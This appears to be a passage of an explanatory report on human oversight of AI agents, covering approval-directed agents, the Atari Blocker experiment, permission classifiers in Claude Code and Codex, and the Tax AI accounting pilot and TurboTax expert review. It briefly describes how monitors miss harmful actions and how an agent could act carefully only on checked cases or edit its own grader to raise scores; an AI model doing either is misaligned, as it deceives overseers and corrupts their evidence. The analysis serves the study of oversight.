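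With so few questions, one person can oversee many agents. Christiano imagines an overseer responsible for a warehouse of thousands of machines, who carefully reviews a few decisions a day. She can spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds, so her answers should contain fewer mistakes than quick approvals would. Her answers can also be used to train similar machines, so each one needs less human review.

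This approach depends on software that can predict the overseer's judgments, which Christiano says is not guaranteed in a complex field. He expects it to be possible by the time AI reaches roughly human level, because the predictions never require more than human ability. The system must also be unable to foresee which cases it will ask her about. Otherwise it could predict carefully in those cases and carelessly in the others, and her answers could not be used to judge its accuracy in the others.

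If the system predicts the overseer's answers well, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake she would have made herself. If it predicts them poorly, it makes errors that she would have caught. Christiano argues that the system should never stop consulting her altogether, because it needs fresh examples and she may forget what she is supposed to be doing if she is consulted very rarely.

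Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, another of his essays, describes an agent that chooses actions only by predicting which one the overseer would rate highest after long thought. One example shows how plain yes-or-no ratings may lead the agent to take a bad risk. The agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If she instead rated a fatal crossing at −200, the expected rating would fall to about −1 and the agent would not cross. A record of approvals and refusals contains no such penalties, so someone has to add them separately.

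### Atari games as an early test

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a substitute overseer on agents learning to play Atari games. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned points. Such an agent normally has to do something harmful before it can learn to avoid it, and the researchers wanted to prevent even the first harmful action.

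For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched an agent play a slowed-down game and blocked any harmful action before it took effect. The software substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on the person's decisions about what to block. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The researchers set it to block actions even when the estimated chance of harm was fairly low, because a needless block does little damage.

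Nothing in an Atari game is really harmful, so they chose an outcome in each game to forbid.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game. When the researchers penalised forbidden actions without blocking them, the agents never completely stopped attempting those actions. Even an agent that had mastered Pong with the Blocker in place attempted the forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes, probably because it rarely experienced the penalty any more and kept forgetting it. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked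 on agents it had not encountered before, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

Road Runner was harder because a player can die in more ways. The agent could also earn more points by dying and repeating part of Level 1 than by going on to Level 2, so trial and error reinforced any death that the Blocker failed to recognise. An early Blocker kept deaths very low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that looked different from the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

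Mistakes in the training labels caused some of the Blocker's failures. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A firm that trains a substitute on its reviewers' decisions would probably also benefit from having someone recheck those decisions first.

### The cost of learning from rare errors

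Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time a person must spend watching before the classifier has enough examples:

*C* = *t* · *ρ* · *N*<sub>cat</sub>.

Here *t* is the time needed to judge one action, *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of harmful examples the classifier needs, and *ρ* is the number of actions a person must check to find one harmful example. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N*<sub>cat</sub> was 120, which multiply to a little over four hours.

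*ρ* was so low because a new agent kept making the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such an agent, they would have needed about 110 days of watching around the clock to collect the same 120 examples, even though the rule was simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen. The paper estimates at least a year of watching for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent takes far longer to reach all the places it can fall.

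Suppose a substitute needs 120 examples of some error in tax returns, and each return takes half an hour to review. If the error occurs in one return in ten, reviewers need 600 hours to find that many examples. If it occurs in one return in a thousand, they need 60,000 hours. And 120 examples may be far too few for an error that takes many forms. So as an agent improves, collecting examples of its remaining errors takes more review time. A firm should keep the corrections from its agent's worst early months, because it may never again get so many examples in so little time.

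To reduce the human hours needed, Saunders and colleagues suggest making an agent seek out harmful actions early in training, or having a person watch only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory. The second idea needs a rule that recognises every new kind of danger, and making that rule is nearly as hard as building the Blocker. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to take over from a robot, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still step in if this agent fails.

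Modern language models need fewer examples because they can already predict some of what people object to. Christiano gives the example that anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model makes such predictions. They asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools, and had a model predict each person's decisions from that person's other answers and those of similar people.

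The model correctly predicted whether participants would allow a request 85.1% of the time. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so a rule that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time, slightly better than the model's 66.9% with no record of the person's earlier decisions. Even with the full record, the model allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only about a quarter of requests, and the user would have had to decide the rest. The test also used only the answers "always share" and "never share", which probably made it easier than real use.

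Participants disagreed most about items such as account credentials and passports, and least about music listening history. Other people's answers therefore helped least with the data that could do the most harm if misused.

### Programmers' approval habits

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, have produced a much larger record of human approvals. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's data, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

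Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Growing trust may explain only part of the change. Anthropic acknowledges in its report, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product initially asked about every action, so some users may have been changing a setting they had never wanted.

Users who still get the prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even careful people would be expected to approve most of them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, which makes it doubtful training data. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they may judge more carefully when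 they can see what the agent is trying to do.

The prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a script may give only the script's name and not show the code inside it that deletes files.

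Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a command that was clearly dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so the figures may exaggerate programmers' carelessness.

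If reviewers approve dangerous commands with a quick click, a model that imitates them would learn to do the same. Christiano's proposal depends on predicting what the overseer would say after careful thought, which a quick click doesn't show. A firm that consults its accountants on only a thousand decisions can give them time to think each one through.

### Classifiers that approve in the user's place

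Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that now gives the approvals users used to give. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without approval, since a user can undo such edits. Before most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed command and decides whether the user has authorised the command. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first does a quick check that errs towards blocking. It then reasons at more length about only the actions that the check flagged, and most of those go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

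This classifier follows written rules, whereas the Atari Blocker learned from a person's blocks. Anthropic therefore didn't need thousands of dangerous examples to get started, but it did need some for testing, and it had only 52 from real use. Each of these required an agent to attempt something dangerous and someone to notice and label it. The classifier let through 17% of the 52, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

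In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so better detection of dangerous commands would not have prevented them. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement in Codex, its coding agent. A second agent replaces the user as reviewer, while the limits on the coding agent stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. The coding agent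 found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so the company wrote artificial ones. The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, likewise wrote 128 prompts to test Anthropic's classifier. Each prompt made the goal clear but not the limits on what the agent could touch. Writing artificial cases saves months of waiting for real ones, but the tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

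In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's main evidence was that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%.

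That is good evidence that the classifier is better than a person clicking through prompts, although it comes from the company that sells the product. An accountant who reads each return carefully is much harder to match. Anthropic says the change is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

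### Random consultation and its cost

A substitute for the human overseer may be least reliable in the rare cases that made people want oversight. The Atari results support this concern when harm takes many forms. Anthropic's error rates, 0.4% on ordinary actions and 17% on dangerous ones, also support it.

Overall accuracy would not show how many harmful actions a classifier misses. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million actions, 100 would be harmful, and a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would let through 17 of them. A model that approved everything would let through all 100 and still be right 99.99% of the time. If an overseer judged a random thousand actions, there would be a 90% chance that none were harmful. In that case, the model that approved everything would make no errors, while the classifier would wrongly block about four harmless actions.

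Christiano's answer is to keep consulting the overseer at random for as long as the system runs. This works well against failures that become common. After the Road Runner agent found its new way of dying, checking a thousand random frames would have revealed about two deaths at the average rate of 0.002 per frame, and probably more once the agent was regularly exploiting that method. The researchers could then have stopped the game and retrained the Blocker.

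Rare failures take many more checks to find. If 17 in every million approved actions are harmful, an overseer would have to check nearly 60,000 on average to find one. To show that harmful actions make up less than one in 100,000 approvals, she would need about 300,000 checks without finding any, by the 3/*n* bound. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours. A company whose agents take billions of actions could do this, but an accounting firm that files 10,000 returns doesn't have enough returns to check. Firms using the same agent could pool their answers, as Christiano suggests for similar machines, but only if their clients and cases are alike.

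A more efficient method is to consult the overseer more often about actions that are more likely to be harmful, while giving every action some chance of selection. Suppose a simple rule marks 10,000 of the million actions as risky, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the overseer spends 900 of her thousand consultations on the marked actions and 100 on the rest, she would see about eight harmful actions on average. A random sample of a thousand actions would contain a harmful one only about a tenth of the time. She would almost certainly see none of the ten harmful actions that the rule failed to mark, and those may well be the ones nobody had anticipated.

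Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes routinely sending a random sample of approved actions to a person. The user mainly sees actions the classifier has refused, so her recorded answers contain little about actions it wrongly approved.

Random consultation also doesn't prevent harm if the overseer answers after the agent has acted. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings the overseer should sometimes make the agent wait for her real answer, even when it has predicted that answer correctly, so that it will also ask when it is confident but wrong. This delays many cases where the agent was right. A tax firm can often accept the delay in February, when a return can wait a day for an accountant, but much less easily in the week before the filing deadline.

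## Tax AI at Crete's accounting firms: corrections that improve the agent

In the 2026 filing season, accountants at Crete Professionals Alliance, an American network of accounting firms, checked tax returns drafted by an agent called Tax AI. An accountant approved every return. The companies behind Tax AI recorded the accountants' corrections and used them to improve the agent's code during the season.

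Thrive Holdings, the investment company that owns Crete, buys accounting and IT firms and places its own engineers in them. In 2025 Crete planned to spend more than $500 million over two years buying accounting firms and equipping them with OpenAI-powered tools (The Star, *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*, 2025). Engineers from Thrive Holdings and OpenAI then built Tax AI over about six months. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (2026) is the main account of the pilot. It was written by Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, all of whom work for either Thrive Holdings or OpenAI.

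Crete's network had more than 30 firms, which prepared tens of thousands of returns each season. On a fairly complex return, data entry alone can take eight hours. Tax AI processed 7,000 returns for the firms that joined the pilot, on Form 1040 for individuals and Form 1041 for estates and trusts. An accountant uploaded the client's files with any notes, and Tax AI entered the data into the firm's tax software for her to review. It started with simple documents, such as W-2s and the 1099s that report interest and other income. Later it also handled K-1s, which report a person's share of a partnership's or trust's income, and schedules such as the one for rental property.

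### A rented cabin, from the client's files to a code change

Suppose a client owns a flat she lets all year and a cabin she let for 190 days and used herself for 10. She sends her accountant a spreadsheet, some emails, a photo of handwritten notes and one long scan of the bills for both properties. The client is invented, but the steps are those Srinivasan and colleagues describe.

Tax AI first organises the files, splits the scan into separate documents and classifies each one. It then extracts the values that belong on Schedule E, the sheet for rental income. These include the rent, the expenses and the "fair rental days", the days the owner let the property at a market rent. It cites where in the files it found each value. Finally, it maps the values to the matching fields in the tax software.

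With a citation, the accountant can check the cabin's insurance premium against the bill without searching the whole folder. An empty field has no citation, so she can spot a missing value only if she knows what should be there. Suppose Tax AI leaves the cabin's fair rental days blank because the number appears only in an email. The tax rules use that number to divide the cabin's shared costs between rental and personal use. With 190 rental days out of 200, the client can deduct 95% of those costs, or $11,400 if they total $12,000. The accountant finds the email, enters 190, approves the return and files it.

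Software then compares Tax AI's draft with the filed return, field by field. For the cabin, it stores a row with the expected value of 190, Tax AI's blank, and a mark for whether the difference looks like one the engineers could act on. It groups this row with similar ones from other returns. For rentals, these groups might show that Tax AI often missed the rental days, mishandled "other expenses" or confused two properties in the same set of files.

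Once a group has passed review, it becomes a test made up of representative client files and the values a correct draft would contain. OpenAI's Codex then looks for the cause of the error. Tax AI may have no place to store the value, may have read the wrong document, or may have extracted the value correctly but lost it while transferring it to the tax software. In the cabin's case, Codex might find that the code looks for rental days only in spreadsheets, and extend it to search emails too.

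Codex reruns the rental-days test, then a broader set of tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. If the results are good, it proposes the code change to an engineer for review. After the engineers ship the change, Tax AI should find the rental days in the next client's email.

### What the trace has to contain

Early in the pilot, the engineers could see that an accountant had changed a value but often couldn't tell why, so they had to follow up case by case. They then made the product store a fuller trace that links the source files, the extracted values and their citations, the entries in the tax software, the accountant's changes and the filed return.

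A record of the intermediate steps shows where a failure happened. If Tax AI extracted 190 from the email but the field in the tax software is empty, the mapping failed. If it extracted nothing, the problem came earlier. A record of only the draft and the filed return would look the same in both cases.

Even a full trace can miss what happens outside the software, as the records of Facebook M probably missed its contractors' phone calls. If the accountant had phoned the client to ask about the cabin, the number 190 would appear in the filed return but in none of the files. Tax AI could then pass a test built from that return only by guessing the number. The right fix would be to have Tax AI ask the accountant, and somebody has to notice that this case differs from the one with the email.

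### Why a changed value need not be an error

The filed return can differ from the draft even when Tax AI worked correctly. Srinivasan and colleagues list several causes, and the table gives an example of each.

| Cause of the difference | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or misread value | Tax AI overlooks the rental days in an email | Write a test and repair the extraction |
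| Mapping mistake | The cabin's insurance ends up under the flat | Repair the mapping |
| Unsupported field | Tax AI has no code for an unusual expense | Decide whether to add it |
| Accountant's preference | She lists gutter cleaning under repairs instead of maintenance | Leave the agent alone |
| Value carried forward | The tax software copies the cabin's purchase price from last year's return | Stop counting it as an error |
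| Later change | The client sends a corrected bill after Tax AI has drafted the return | Stop counting it as an error |
| Tax judgment | The accountant decides that a new deck is an improvement to deduct over many years | Leave it to the accountant |

A repeated correction doesn't always mean the software made an error. An accountant who prefers to treat gutter cleaning a certain way will make the same correction on every return she handles, and the software may well group those corrections together. If Codex then changed the code to match, every other accountant in the network would get her preference. Checking whether all the corrections come from one person or one firm would catch some of these cases.

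Accountants helped the engineers work out which differences were real failures. When the evidence is ambiguous, or the task isn't safe to automate, the case goes to the product team instead of Codex. This is more careful than Argonaut's practice of counting every line a reviewer changed as a corrected error. But Srinivasan and colleagues don't say how many differences they set aside as harmless, and that number affects how accurate Tax AI appears.

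### Repairing the code around the model

In the loop that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, corrections lead to changes in the code around the model, such as the list of fields to extract or the rules for choosing a document. OpenAI and Thrive may also be training models on company data and expert feedback. They planned to do so when they announced their partnership in late 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI partners with Thrive to embed AI in accounting and IT services* (2025).

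An engineer can read a code change like this before it takes effect and undo it if it causes trouble. Changing the code also takes fewer examples than training usually does. The Atari researchers needed 120 harmful actions to train a classifier for one simple rule in Pong, but a handful of tax returns where the rental days were in an email might be enough to show what is wrong with the code.

The time a repair saves is proportional to how often the fault occurs. If entering the missing rental days takes two minutes and 1,000 returns a season need it, the repair saves about 33 hours every season. Pooling traces from many firms helps reveal less common faults. A fault in one return in 500 would appear about 14 times in 7,000 returns, but a single firm with 200 returns would probably not see it. A fault in one return in 5,000 would appear only once or twice even in the pooled traces, so it would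 probably never form a group, and the accountants would have to keep catching it themselves.

Tax AI took about six weeks, with substantial oversight from engineers, to reach 90% precision and recall on rental property. Precision is the share of entered values that were correct, and recall is the share of required values that it entered correctly. At that level, a return with twenty rental values would still need about two corrections on average. The tests and code from this work made it easier to support similar forms, including Schedule C for self-employment and Schedule A for itemised deductions.

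The engineers gave Codex its own copy of the code to work in and let it read, but not alter, the traces, client files and filed returns. The copy it could edit also contained the tests and the grader, the program that decides which differences count as errors. Changing the grader is sometimes the right repair, for instance when it penalises Tax AI for a value that the tax software carried forward from last year. But such a change could also raise Tax AI's score without improving any drafts. Engineers reviewing a change to the grader should therefore also score the old drafts with the new grader, to see how much of the gain comes from the grading.

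### Reading 25%, 86% and 97%

The team measured accuracy by counting the returns with at least 75%, at least 90%, or all of their fields correct. At launch, a quarter of returns reached the 75% level, and within six weeks 86% did. Srinivasan and colleagues report even faster growth at the two higher levels, but a share can grow quickly and still be small, as it would in a fivefold rise from 2% to 10%.

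They also state that Tax AI drafts returns with "up to 97%" accuracy. Some press accounts combined this figure with the separate 25% figure. Miller (2026), in *Transforming Tax Preparation with AI*, wrote that the system "improved from 25% to 97% accuracy in six weeks". But the 25% is the share of returns above a threshold, while the 97% is a best case and presumably a share of fields.

The published shares say surprisingly little about the average return. At launch, 25% of returns had between 75% and 100% of their fields right, and the others had anything from none to just under 75%. The average could therefore have been as low as

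0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 0% ≈ 19%,

or nearly as high as

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 75% ≈ 81%.

The same calculation after six weeks gives an average between 64.5% and 96.5%, so 97% can't have been the average across those returns if each counts equally. The 97% figure may come from a later date, an easier kind of return or a different way of counting.

A threshold can also make a moderate improvement look dramatic. If the returns' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of six percentage points, raising the average from 71% to 81.5% would lift the share above the threshold from 25% to 86%. The real increase in the average may have been much larger, but the two shares alone aren't enough to determine it.

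The measure also combines mistakes with missing features. If Tax AI had no code for rental property in its first weeks, a return with three rented houses could hardly have reached 75%, however well Tax AI read the other documents. Adding support for rental property improves Tax AI and saves the accountant typing, but it doesn't show that Tax AI makes fewer mistakes on the fields it already handled. An accountant would want to know that before checking those fields less closely.

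The mix of returns changed during those six weeks too. Tax AI handled harder work as the season went on, which should have lowered its scores, so the improvement on comparable returns may have been larger than the published rise. But the published rise may also overstate the improvement, because the team could score a return only after the accountant had filed it. Accountants often get extensions for their most complicated clients, and those returns would have been missing from the scores in April. Scoring the same set of returns with the launch version and the later version would remove both problems.

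Even a return with 75% of its fields right needs a lot of work. If it has sixty fields, fifteen may be wrong or missing.

### A third less time and half as many returns again

Srinivasan and colleagues report that Tax AI saved accountants about a third of their preparation time and increased throughput by about 50%. These are the same fact. If a return takes two-thirds as long, an accountant can prepare

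1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5

times as many in the same hours. Current, as Crete has called itself since June 2026, gave the average time saved as 31%, which would raise throughput by about 45%.

The saving lowers the hours per return, but accountants still review every return, so ten times as many returns would take nearly seven times as many accountant hours.

Better data entry can also save only so much time. Suppose a return used to take twelve hours, eight of them for data entry. Cutting the total by a third saves four hours, or half the data entry. If Tax AI did all the data entry perfectly, the accountant would still need the other four hours, so she could prepare three times as many returns as before. To prepare more than that, she would have to spend less time on checking, judgment or clients' questions.

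Both companies mention one accountant who spent 180 hours preparing returns last year and 15 this year. She cut her hours by 92%, three times the average cut of 31%, so many of her colleagues must have saved less than 31%. Neither company says how many returns she prepared each year. She used some of the time she saved to call every client and go through the return with them, which might also turn up facts that weren't in the files.

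The 31% is hard to interpret without knowing what Current compared. Neither company describes a control group of similar returns that accountants prepared without Tax AI in the same season. Firms that join a pilot may be unusually keen on new software, or may have been improving their procedures anyway. A saving of this size is believable because so much of the work is typing, but Tax AI's own contribution could be much smaller or larger.

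### When the accountant misses an error

The filed return is Tax AI's answer key, so any error that the accountant misses counts as a correct answer. Let *e* be the share of fields that Tax AI gets wrong and *c* the accountants' catch rate. Let *d* be the share of fields that the accountants change for other reasons, such as preference. The share of fields that differ from the filed return is then

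*e · c* + *d*.

Suppose Tax AI fills in 1,000 fields and gets 50 wrong. If the accountants catch 80% of the errors and change nothing else, they correct 40 fields, and Tax AI appears to be 96% accurate when it is really 95% accurate. If they grow used to good drafts and catch only 40%, they correct 20 fields, and the apparent accuracy rises to 98%. Tax AI hasn't changed, but the number of wrong fields in the filed returns has gone from 10 to 30.

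Less careful checking would also save time, so both of the pilot's main results, on accuracy and on hours, would look better if Crete's accountants had started to skim. Nothing suggests that they did, but this kind of automation bias wouldn't show up in the published figures.

Preferences and other harmless changes lower the figure instead. If the accountants in the first case had also changed 20 correct fields, Tax AI would appear only 94% accurate. Once the grader learned to ignore such changes, the figure would return to 96% with no improvement in the drafts. Srinivasan and colleagues don't say whether they scored the launch returns and the later ones with the same grader.

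Errors that accountants miss may also affect what Tax AI learns. At the least, a missed error never becomes a test, because the draft and the filed return agree. If every accountant overlooks a plausible mistake by Tax AI, the loop therefore has no test that would prompt a fix.

The tests can even preserve such a mistake. Suppose Tax AI had entered 200 rental days for the cabin by including the ten days the owner used it, and the accountant had accepted the figure. If that return later became part of the broader set of tests, the expected value would be 200. A repair that correctly produced 190 would then fail, and Codex might abandon it.

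Accountants can also introduce errors. If several people at one firm misunderstand a rule in the same way, their corrections form a consistent group. Codex could then spread the misunderstanding to every firm in the network unless another accountant recognises it when reviewing the group.

The IRS will catch some errors without any effort by the firm. It compares returns with the W-2s and 1099s it receives from employers and banks, and writes to taxpayers when the amounts don't match. Those letters arrive months later and would be little help with the cabin, because nobody else reports the owner's rental days to the IRS.

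The firm could get better evidence by having a second accountant redo a random sample of returns from the clients' files, without seeing Tax AI's drafts or the filed returns. A third person would settle the differences. For 300 returns at eight hours each, the second accountant's work would take 2,400 hours, or less if most were simple. Comparing the returns would show how many errors remain in the filed versions and how many the first accountant had caught. It would also give the engineers tests with carefully checked answers.

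### What the accountants and engineers still decide

Tax AI took over much of the data entry. It sorts the documents, extracts the values and enters them in the tax software, and it handled more kinds of forms as the season went on. Codex began to investigate failures and draft repairs, which engineers had previously done case by case.

The accountants still correct the values, review the returns and approve the final filings. A person also still has the legal duties of signing a return. Engineers remain responsible for the product's design and for shipping changes. The agent can't change itself without an engineer's approval, although Srinivasan and colleagues call it "self-improving".

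Neither company has said that it plans to leave returns unreviewed, but the traces could eventually provide evidence for checking some fields less. If accountants had compared 3,000 wage entries with the W-2s and changed none, the error rate for wages would be below about 0.1%, by the 3/*n* bound. Simple fields like wages would reach that count quickly because most clients have a job, while unusual rental expenses might take many seasons. The calculation works only if the accountants compared each entry with the form, and a trace with no correction doesn't show whether they did.

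### Accounts of Tax AI since May 2026

The later accounts add little independent evidence. In June, Current reported accuracy of "up to 98 percent" for the same 7,000 returns, one point above the May figure. The managing partner of Larson Gross, one of the first firms in the pilot, said in the company's press release that the team had delivered what it promised, but she gave no figures. Current was already helping the rest of its firms adopt the tool.

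By August, the accuracy claim was no longer qualified with "up to". Dina (2026), in *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*, reported 98% accuracy on more than 7,000 returns and time savings of over 30%. Dina also noted that all of these figures come from Thrive, that nobody has audited them or published a baseline, and that 98% means little without defining what counts as a miss.

The people who produced the pilot's figures all work for companies that gain if it looks successful, though this doesn't make the figures false. Thrive Capital, which set up Thrive Holdings, is a major investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings*. PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* reports that OpenAI's head of applied research also has a role at Thrive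 Holdings. OpenAI sells Codex, and Thrive Holdings was raising money from outside investors that summer.

Watson (2026), an accountant, finds in *AI Tax Prep in 2026* that most AI tax tools extract data or prepare part of a return, and that transferring their work to the tax software is still the weak point. The firm's own software then runs calculations and consistency checks, and accountants remain heavily involved in finishing the return. Watson was not assessing Tax AI, but his description fits a tool that fills in the tax software and saves about a third of the time.

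Thrive Holdings and OpenAI are now using the same loop for bookkeeping, audits and IT support, where it may be harder to apply. A tax return has labelled fields and a filing date, so software can easily compare the filed return with the draft. An audit paper contains much more prose and judgment, and two good auditors could word the same finding differently.

Current had more than 50 accounting firms by August. The accuracy measured in the pilot may not carry over to the new firms, whose clients and habits will differ. Current could use the expansion to run the controlled comparison the pilot lacked. It could randomly choose which firms get Tax AI first, record hours at all of them, and have accountants who haven't seen the original returns redo a random sample from both groups. This would give the first estimate of time saved that uses a control group, though the estimate would be rough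 because each group would have few firms.

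## Intuit's tax experts: answering questions for millions of filers at the deadline

Intuit, an American software company, makes TurboTax, a program for preparing your own tax return. Customers can pay extra to ask a human tax expert questions or to have the expert do the whole return. At Crete's firms an accountant can leave a draft until the next morning, but a TurboTax customer who gets stuck on the evening of April 15, the filing deadline, needs an answer that night. Intuit therefore needs enough experts to cover its busiest hour as well as the season's total work.

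TurboTax customers filed 39 million returns in the 2026 season, about 2% fewer than the year before, according to Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026). But the number of customers using TurboTax Live, Intuit's name for its expert services, grew by 38%. More than three-quarters of the added customers had previously used TurboTax without an expert. Intuit's remarks give only the growth rate, so the number of returns that involved an expert is unclear.

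Intuit (2025) reported having 13,000 experts in its network but didn't say how many work full-time or only during tax season. In May 2026, Intuit announced a cut of about 17% in its full-time staff but didn't say whether it affected the experts (*Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks*, 2026).

Even 13,000 experts couldn't read every return. If each worked 30 hours a week for the 15-week season, they would have 5.85 million hours, or nine minutes for each of the 39 million returns. They can give some customers much more time because many others never contact them.

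Facebook's M also needed more staff as it gained users, but M was free. TurboTax Live brought in 53% of TurboTax's $5.3 billion revenue, according to Intuit's annual results. That is about $216,000 per expert. Intuit can afford to add experts as long as customers pay for them, so it has much less reason than Facebook had to remove human staff from the service.

### How a question reaches an expert

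Intuit sells two kinds of expert help. With Expert Assist, customers prepare their own returns and can ask experts for help. With Expert Full Service, they upload their documents and an expert prepares and signs the return.

Intuit says its software automates data entry for 90% of the most commonly used tax forms. A conventional tax program calculates the return, and a language model explains the result, for example why a refund is smaller than last year's. An Intuit vice president said in AARP's *Tax Preparers Are Using AI to Help You File Your Returns*, updated for the 2025 season, that generative AI wasn't yet accurate enough to do the calculations.

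When a customer asks for help, software chooses an expert based on what the customer needs, what each expert knows and who is free. Expert Assist customers can't book a particular expert. According to Intuit's *How do I connect with a tax expert in TurboTax Experts?*, experts take notes during a call, and the next expert reads them before continuing.

The software may suggest talking to an expert, but in Intuit's descriptions the customer decides whether to do so, and that decision depends on what the customer notices. Someone who subtracted a bank penalty from her interest, as the agent in the first section did, would see the right total income and have no reason to call. Accounting Today's *Intuit infuses Credit Karma, TurboTax with AI agents* reports Intuit's assurance that the AI doesn't file automatically and that a human makes the final decision, but for customers who never contact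 an expert, that human is the taxpayer.

### What a final review covers

Expert Assist includes a final review before filing. Intuit said in 2024 that the software first checks the calculations and looks for missing forms and data. The customer then lists any questions or concerns, and the expert discusses them. This usual procedure seems narrower than Intuit suggested in 2025, when it said the review "ensures your taxes are accurate".

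A customer can also ask for a line-by-line review. According to Intuit's *What if I need my return completely reviewed?*, the expert needs more documents for this and usually takes a few business days. IRS rules require the expert to sign and file the return if the advice will substantially affect it, and Intuit doesn't charge extra for this.

| Kind of help | What the expert examines | Who signs as preparer |
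|---|---|---|
| Question or ordinary final review | The points the customer raises | Usually nobody, as the customer prepared the return |
| Line-by-line review | Every line, with supporting documents | The expert |
| Expert Full Service | The documents, from which the expert prepares the return | The expert |

The ordinary final review is therefore narrower than the full review at Crete's firms. If an expert answers three questions correctly, the rest of the return may still contain errors.

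A short call can also become a much larger job if the expert finds that the return needs substantial advice, which makes the experts' workload hard to predict. This is especially awkward close to the deadline, when a customer may not have a few business days left and would probably need an extension.

### What the guarantee pays for

Intuit advertises "100% accuracy", but it also guarantees compensation for some errors. According to Intuit's *Expert Full Service*, the company pays IRS or state penalties and interest that result from a mistake in TurboTax's calculations, or from an expert's mistake while advising on a topic, reviewing a section or signing the return as preparer. The guarantee on calculations lasts seven years from filing.

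The customer still owes any additional tax. Suppose an expert wrongly tells the client from the first section to file as head of household, and the IRS later asks for the missing $975 plus a 20% penalty. Intuit would pay the $195 penalty and the interest, and she would pay the $975. If the expert's mistake had made her overpay, Intuit would have no penalty to reimburse. Under a separate guarantee, Intuit refunds the TurboTax fee if she gets a larger refund by amending the return with another preparer or program.

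Intuit says a customer can claim for a calculation error only if she has double-checked her entries and believes they are right. A wrong entry she never raised with an expert therefore seems to fall outside both guarantees. Intuit's summary of the guarantees also doesn't mention wrong answers from its AI assistant.

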